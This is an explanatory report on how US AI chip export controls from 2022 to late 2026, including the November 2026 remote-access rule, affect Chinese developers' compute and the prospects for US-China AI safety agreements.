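# International AI safety commitments under unequal chip export controls

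## Background: compute, the chip controls and safety commitments

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a state to test, limit, delay or report on AI systems to reduce risk. An export control is a government rule that forbids or licenses the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or services to named destinations or users. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that developers need for advanced AI. American and Chinese parties who try to agree on safety therefore have unequal access to these chips, and the US government has much of the control over what the Chinese side can buy. Whether both parties would join such an agreement and keep it depends a good deal on the details of the controls, which have changed almost every year.

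### Compute and the few who supply it

Compute means computing capacity, including chips, the data centres that house them and the power that supplies them. Developers need it first for training, in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters, often hundreds of billions of them) until the model's outputs fit a vast body of text, code and images. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far too many for ordinary computers. Over many generations of models, developers have found that more training compute produces more capable models, though with diminishing returns and only when data and methods keep pace.

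Running a finished model takes far less compute per answer than training it did, roughly two operations per parameter per token, but the total grows with use. A company with millions of customers, or with software agents that work on a task for hours, can use more compute to run its models than it used to train them. It also needs compute for the experiments that lead to the next model and for the tests that show whether the current one is safe. A chip shortage affects all of these uses, including safety testing.

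Few firms can relieve such a shortage. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and AMD is its nearest rival among chip sellers. Both are American, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make almost all the fast memory that sits beside each chip. China has its own AI chip makers, chiefly Huawei, but they trail the leaders.

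A government with authority over a few points in this chain can therefore regulate most of the world's supply. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export rules can apply to a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology. National Law Review (2026) notes that a chip covered by the rule stays covered even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

### How a chip control works

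The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American export rules. A control starts from a list of items. Entry 3A090 on the department's list covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a given chip falls under the entry depends on its performance, for which the rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. A US tariff note of January 2026, which the customs firm Gomsa (2026) reproduces, gives the formula:

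TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's H100, on which developers trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. It performs twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting its speed at a different precision. Since October 2023, the main threshold in entry 3A090 has been a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance for their area.

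TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which matters a great deal for running models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory. It was legal to sell under the 2023 thresholds and still useful to a Chinese developer, which partly explains why Washington kept changing its policy on it.

Exporters can still send a listed chip to most countries without a licence, so they must next check the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters,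 in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the chips were going. This second requirement depends on the end user, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS restated the requirement on 31 May 2026, in guidance that *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises, because changes to other rules had left exporters unsure whether it still applied.

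A licence requirement allows exports that officials approve, so its strictness depends on their review policy. Officials may presume approval, presume denial, or judge each application on its facts with no presumption either way. A government can substantially loosen or tighten a control by changing this policy, without changing the list of chips or the thresholds.

### The US rules from 2022 to early 2026

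The first of the current controls came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that it covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, supercomputing and chip manufacturing. The declared aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The original test considered both a chip's processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with the same processing power but slower connections.

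BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the main change was that performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, replaced connection speed as the second measure. The new rules also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips to China through intermediaries, and introduced the headquarters test.

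In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) likened the scheme to the Allied powers' rationing system in the First World War. The United States and 18 allies would have had almost free access to chips, and arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national quotas measured in TPP. Small orders would have been exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26,900,000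 TPP per buyer per year, which is about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the spring of 2025, then allowed them in July. Press reports in August said the sellers would in return pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China. The deal had little effect because Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20, and Nvidia stopped producing it that month, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*.

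In December 2025 President Trump offered a much stronger chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent fee. It has the same processing performance as the H100, with more and faster memory. The formal rule followed in mid-January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for buyers in China and Macau. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* lists what the parties had to accept in return:

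- An independent laboratory tests the chips before they leave for China.
- China receives at most half the volume that the seller has sold to American customers, and Nvidia certifies that enough H200s remain in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer demonstrates adequate security procedures and does not use the chips for military purposes.

So a licence can carry conditions on the buyer's conduct, but none on this list covers how the buyer tests its models or responds to bad results.

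The tariff note that Gomsa reproduces targets imported chips in two very narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in one band and AMD's comparable MI325X falls in the other. This suggests that the government meant to collect the fee as an import duty when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

By March 2026, Washington had authorised only a small number of exports and Nvidia had still earned no data-centre revenue from China, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. Officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 chips per customer, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately said they wanted. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by July the telecommunications company ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance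 on the list of permitted buyers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, and Beijing still decided whether any of the permitted chips could enter China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules dealt with the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time over a network on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that from about 2023, Chinese firms could not buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them, and that data centres serving this trade appeared in nearby countries.

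BIS released its answer on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, a form which, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains, allows the department to bypass much of the normal rulemaking process. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, so the text could still change. (Readers who consult it will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence"; an executive order has changed the government's term.)

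The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) centres on a new licence requirement. It applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre, "wherever located", that gives a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to a "significant volume" of compute. Some early press accounts wrongly took the restriction to cover only data centres inside embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a "significant volume" is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the TPP of all the chips added together.

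At 15,840 TPP per H100, 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s.

A cluster of 750 H100s training around the clock with 16-bit numbers performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming it achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, a fair figure for a large training run. It would need about thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company could fine-tune models or serve a modest number of customers with a cluster no larger than this, but it could not train a leading model in a few months, at least not at a single site. The 75,000 H200s that officials considered allowing each Chinese customer to buy would provide roughly a hundred times as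 much computing power.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and workloads as one system. By that description, a company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each one. It would have trouble training one large model that way, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. Running finished models would be easier, because separate sites can answer separate customers.

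BIS tried to close the more obvious gaps in the rule, which covers access through an intermediary and applies to chips already in place if a data centre later starts to serve such customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and that if the data centre will not provide it, the exporter is presumed to know that the data centre serves customers the rule covers. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

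The same document requires licences for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the rule's own summary does not. The document also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on customers that design chips, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, 26,900,000 TPP a year counted as a low amount for an ordinary buyer, whereas less than half as much now counts as significant for a Chinese tenant.

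Lawyers have argued most about a passage in the preamble, where BIS maintains that renting to Chinese firms on a large scale was already illegal under the 2023 rule whenever such a firm took more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS also invites companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice that WilmerHale quotes. Oddly, the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. A Chinese official judging an American promise of access to chips would have reason to notice both the contested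 reading of the 2023 rule and the odd authorship.

### Pledges, laws and agreements between states

People use "commitment" for three different things in AI safety. The loosest is a company's pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the risk levels at which they would consider a model too dangerous and to explain how they would stay below them. A company can make such a promise quickly and in technical detail, but it can also rewrite the promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and only its customers, staff and critics can hold it to the original.

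National law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act requires makers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks if they want to sell in the European Union, and regulators can fine them if they don't. Most safety laws are weak in that they apply in only one country or market. Export controls are also national law, but they apply unusually far beyond a country's borders, and they regulate who gets the means to build a model rather than how anyone builds it.

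An agreement between states could in principle cover every developer on both sides, but no court or police force can make the United States and China honour it. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the nearest thing so far to a broad agreement on AI risk, but it contains no specific obligations for either. Any stronger agreement would also have to take effect through the other layers. A promise that Beijing makes to Washington changes what a laboratory in Hangzhou does only if a Chinese rule, or pressure from officials, makes the laboratory comply.

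### Amount, price and control

"Unequal compute" can refer to how much compute each side has, what each side pays for it, or who decides whether the supply continues. One of these can change without the others, as the H200 sales show.

The most visible gap between American and Chinese compute is in the amount. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Reuters that the January 2026 rule would let about two million advanced chips into China, as much compute as a typical leading American AI company owned at the time. The Business Times reported an upper limit of a million, and actual deliveries were far below both figures. Still, any large number of H200s would narrow the gap.

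They would do less to narrow the price gap. Reuters put the H200 at around $27,000. If the seller passes on all of a 25 per cent fee, a Chinese buyer pays up to $6,750 more than an American buyer for the same chip. A firm that uses weaker chips instead spends more on electricity and engineers' time.

American control over China's chip supply can grow even as the gap in compute narrows. Supporters of the sales, led by the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that American chips in China would weaken the incentive of firms like Huawei to catch up. If they are right, China would have more compute but depend more on a government that can cut off the supply. If China built all its chips at home, it would have fewer or worse chips at a higher cost, but no foreign government could cut them off. Beijing also has some control because it can refuse American chips, as its treatment of the H20 showed,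 but refusing them gives it less leverage than Washington gets from withholding them when American chips are better.

These differences matter a lot for a safety agreement. A limit on the size of training runs affects how much compute each side may use, and a subsidy for safety testing would address the price of compute. Neither addresses the worry that a supplier might cut off its partner soon after the partner has given up its alternatives.

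### Why a promise of restraint is hard to make and to keep

Much of the theory in this field starts from the prisoners' dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. In the AI version, two developers each choose whether to develop carefully, which takes time and compute, or to race. Racing wins the lead if the rival is careful and avoids falling behind if the rival races, so both race, and both face a higher risk of disaster than if both had taken care.

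The argument assumes that each developer values the lead more than it fears the extra risk its own haste creates. If a disaster would ruin both developers and racing makes one much more likely, a careful developer facing a careful rival has no reason to start racing. The problem is then one of trust, because each will take care only if it believes the other will, and better information might be enough to solve it. In a true prisoners' dilemma, information alone does not help, and the payoffs have to change. The textbook story also gives both suspects the same choices and prison sentences, whereas under chip controls the two developers have different choices and different payoffs.

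An agreement is the obvious solution, but it can fail on participation or compliance. A party joins only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside, and it may do well enough outside if the others' restraint protects it anyway. Once it has joined, whether it complies depends on what it could gain by cheating, how soon the others would notice, and what they could do about it. The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 were commercial deals with no safety promises, but they ran into both problems. The H20 deal failed on participation because Beijing declined to take part on the terms Washington had agreed to. The doubts about the H200 deal concerned compliance. Khan thought the government would struggle to enforce its customer checks, and the equities analyst Jay Goldberg told Reuters that the volume limits might be hard to police because Chinese companies had found ways around earlier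 ones. Stricter inspection would ease those doubts but give a wary buyer another reason to stay out.

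## What the controls do to restricted developers

The American export controls leave a Chinese AI company with fewer good chips than it wants to buy, raise the cost of each unit of useful computing, and make next year's supply uncertain. Analysts mostly agree on the direction of these effects, but their estimates of the size differ by large factors, mainly because no public register shows which chips Chinese companies own or rent.

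### How much compute China has

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the chips reaching Chinese companies by every route and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

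| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The top two rows come largely from what companies have disclosed about their sales. Almost half of the legal imports are H20s. These 1.5 million or so chips count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, a figure that understates their value for running models. The bottom two rows come from simulations. The analyst gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges 200,000 times and looked at the spread of totals. The accuracy of the results depends on the ranges, which for remote access included a multiplier for clusters that nobody has found yet.

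A companion ChinaTalk article counted workloads instead of chips and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author worked independently but admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a much lower figure for China's share. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, whereas ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had acquired legally. Rented chips add about 5 percentage points, smaller Chinese chip makers about 1, and smuggled chips 2 or 3. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that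 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published larger and more recent estimates. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports them as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips. The two counts use different methods, so the difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million should not be read as six months of growth. China's stock is clearly growing, but its share can still shrink. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026,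 which is more than all the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

### From a shortage to a price

A shortage of compute raises the average price a restricted developer pays. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 and, without controls, would buy 100 units of compute at a price of 1. Under controls, it can rent only 30 units abroad, at 1.3 each, for a total of 39. It spends the remaining 61 on domestic compute at 1.67 per unit, which buys about 36.5 units. It now has 66.5 units at an average price of 100/66.5, or 1.50. The controls have reduced its compute by about a third on the same budget.

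The actual price gap depends on what the chip is for. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000. The Nvidia chip performs about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, compared with 1.67 times in the example. In memory bandwidth per dollar, the two may be equal. By these specifications, a Chinese company pays a heavy premium for training and perhaps very little extra for some of the work of running a finished model. The real gap is wider because Nvidia's better software lets its customers use more of each chip's rated speed.

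The example also assumes that the developer can buy as many domestic chips as it can afford. If Chinese factories could supply it with only 25 units, it would have 55 units in total and about 19 of its budget unspent. A survey of prices would not show this kind of shortage.

ChinaTalk reported that many Chinese computing centres stood idle in 2024, and that in September of that year renting Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. These facts fit a shortage of large, well-run clusters better than a general shortage of chips, since a developer training a leading model has no use for a few hundred chips in a provincial data centre. Later evidence suggests real scarcity. SpaceDaily reported that a limited supply of advanced chips held back Tencent's cloud business in the third quarter of 2025. In 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its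 Chips*, the Beijing start-up Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model because its servers were near capacity.

Doubt about future supply raises the effective cost of foreign chips. Suppose the hypothetical developer must pay for its rented units in advance, and there is a probability p that Washington will cut them off before it can use them. Each unit it expects to receive then costs 1.3/(1 − p), which exceeds the domestic price of 1.67 once p passes about 22 per cent. Above that point, a developer that looks only at expected cost would choose domestic chips despite their higher price, even if Washington had not yet cut anything off.

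Chinese companies have good reason to think p is large. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* recounts that Tencent was reportedly due to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle withdrew in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. The controls could also loosen. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American controls as lying between a deal with China and strict enforcement, and argues that a middle path is more likely than either.

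### Chinese chips

The obvious response for restricted developers is to buy chips from Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

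Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations made a more generous assumption of two million Huawei chips for 2026 and still put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. In June 2026 testimony, Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States, which puts Huawei at about 1 to 2 per cent of the US figure.

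Memory is currently the tightest limit. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that suits only some tasks. The rest depend on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Chinese firms built before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That stockpile will probably run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

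Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is the other difficulty. Because SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain defects. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 per cent for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only about 12 per cent for a die of 800 square millimetres. Huawei cut the dies in its newest AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the example, that would raise the yield from roughly 18 to 35 per cent, but it leaves less silicon per chip.

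These effects are not permanent. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large supply by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that China already has enough compute, because AI work runs in parallel and a developer can use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Huang is partly right, since Huawei is good at connecting chips and plans to sell systems of 8,192 of them. But in a system of that size, data between distant chips must pass through links that many other chips share, which can leave chips idle. Huawei's largest sites are also still small. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*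 (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship data centre has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American one.

Developers have been reluctant to train on Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

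The controls contributed to the shift to Huawei. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China (by rated speed) after Washington tightened the rules on the H20 and official Nvidia exports paused. But Beijing itself later rejected the H20, and it has a policy of self-sufficiency in almost every part of the industry, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway.

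### Renting abroad

Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews, this means growth from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The institute made these projections before the November 2026 rule took effect.

ChinaTalk's November 2026 model puts the share at about a fifth, down from more than a third in its April count. The share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when the count is limited to clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which a developer could use to train a leading model. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The later view is more convincing, because the heavy traffic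 in a training run is between chips in the same building, and a delay between Beijing and Malaysia hardly affects it.

All these figures are uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The four big American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies. The part that outsiders can observe is concentrated in southern Malaysia, where three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese tenants.

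There is some direct evidence that developers use foreign chips for their best models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and concluded that the companies had developed them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. His analysis can't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones. Not all renting is a response to the controls. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would want data centres near them even without the controls.

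The effect of the November rule depends on how much renting it stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays China's supply of compute for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by more than five months. The delay in capability may well be shorter. The rule also has a drawback for Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that open cloud access lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing and keep some leverage over them, both of which it loses if they move to Huawei.

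### More from each chip

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer using scarce chips efficiently. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that could work through problems in steps and performed nearly as well as the best American models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes the episode as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent very capable models from emerging. The famous $6 million figure for R1's training covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built, and leaves out earlier experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

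Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed eighteen times as many, though it might also have performed better.

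The controls better explain DeepSeek's low-level software than its use of mixtures of experts. Other companies had used mixtures of experts before the controls existed, and any developer with a budget has a reason to adopt a cheaper method. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, one of the chips with slower connections that Nvidia sold in China after the 2022 rule, and its engineers wrote low-level software to hide the delays from those connections. American developers with ordinary H100s had much less need for such software.

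Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that the controls unintentionally pushed Chinese researchers to be more efficient. Chan, in testimony of April 2026, more cautiously attributes the Chinese interest in efficiency partly to limits on compute and partly to limited capital and Beijing's own priorities. A start-up that is short of money would economise on chips even without export controls.

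For the developer in the example, methods that produce 1.5 times as much from each unit of compute would make up the whole loss, but they would not restore its position against a rival that adopts the same methods. DeepSeek publishes most of what it finds, so a competitor with 100 units of compute can use it too.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the long trial and error that led to good answers, so the developer gets the results for the price of the queries and a much smaller training run. A company that sells access to its model can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, but it still has to give every customer some answers.

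American officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale. The Chinese government rejects this, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called similar charges about Moonshot entirely unfounded. The chip controls plausibly encourage distillation, since scarce compute makes it more valuable, but it takes few enough resources that a developer trying to catch up would want to use it even with plenty of chips. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for hardware, because a distilled model takes as much compute to run as any other model of its size.

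### Giving the weights away

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. This helps companies that are short of chips, because users abroad supply the chips themselves. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. A developer in Beijing can gain millions of foreign users this way without adding a server. According to Epoch AI, openness may also help developers work with Huawei on software, because they have less to hide.

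The disadvantage of open release is lower revenue, because a cloud company that hosts a free model owes its developer little or nothing. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This leaves less money for chips, so open release can ease a shortage of compute this year and worsen it later.

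Of the restricted developers' responses, open release is the weakest evidence of the controls' effects, since Meta released its Llama models openly for years while it owned more chips than almost anyone. A company behind the leader can also have commercial reasons to release its models openly, such as attracting developers who would otherwise use the leader's product. Open release also carries a new risk. Singh reports that Chinese developers worry about an American ban on their open models, which US policymakers have discussed since Kimi K3 came out in July 2026.

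### How far behind the models are

Analysts usually measure the lag in months, by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, the Institute for Progress estimates a lag of about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours gave the same figure in December 2026.

Other measures give different impressions. On the Arena leaderboard, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, Heffernan reports that the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. With that gap, people would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. But Arena mostly tests everyday requests, which many models can now handle. In a joint assessment, American and British evaluators found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. Qian, in *Why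 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, although commentators often say that China is catching up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months under the controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Half a year is surprisingly little when Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. The Institute for Progress tried to explain the difference. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, and Heffernan reports its conclusion that this alone would imply a lead of 13 months. Distillation, in its view, recovers about half of that. (80,000 Hours applies the factor of 16 to all AI compute. The ownership figures for the end of 2025 put the five big American cloud companies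 ahead of Chinese companies by roughly 14 to 1, and by less if rented and smuggled chips count as Chinese.)

The conversion from compute to months makes sense if the effective compute behind leading models, which counts both more hardware and better methods, grows about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in 13 months and fourfold in 6.5 months. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had a quarter of the American compute rather than a sixteenth. Distillation may explain much of this, but so could efficient training, published American research, or rented chips that the estimate missed, and the length of the lag alone can't show how much each contributed.

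### Slowed, spurred or both

Brundage and Werner hold that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient but, on net, slowed their progress. Both claims can be true because what a developer can achieve depends roughly on C × E, its compute multiplied by its efficiency. In the invented example, the controls reduce C from 100 to 66.5. If scarcity also raises E by 20 per cent, the product is about 80, so the developer is more efficient but can still achieve less than it could without the controls. The controls would leave it better off only if they raised E by more than 50 per cent.

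Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they could have bought chips freely after 2022. Comparing the periods before and after the controls doesn't reveal it either. The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed since then, but it might have narrowed faster with more chips, or more slowly without the pressure to economise. The controls also took effect gradually. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023, so its success shows what a skilled team could do with somewhat restricted American chips and is poor evidence about how the same team would do without any American chips.

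Differences in spending further complicate the comparison. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If the Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without controls, most of the gap in compute would exist anyway. At the growth rate above, losing a third of its compute, as in the example, sets a developer back only about two months. But Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't get the chips to fill their data centres, as the returned applications for 1.12 million H200s suggest, and in that case the controls account for much more of the gap.

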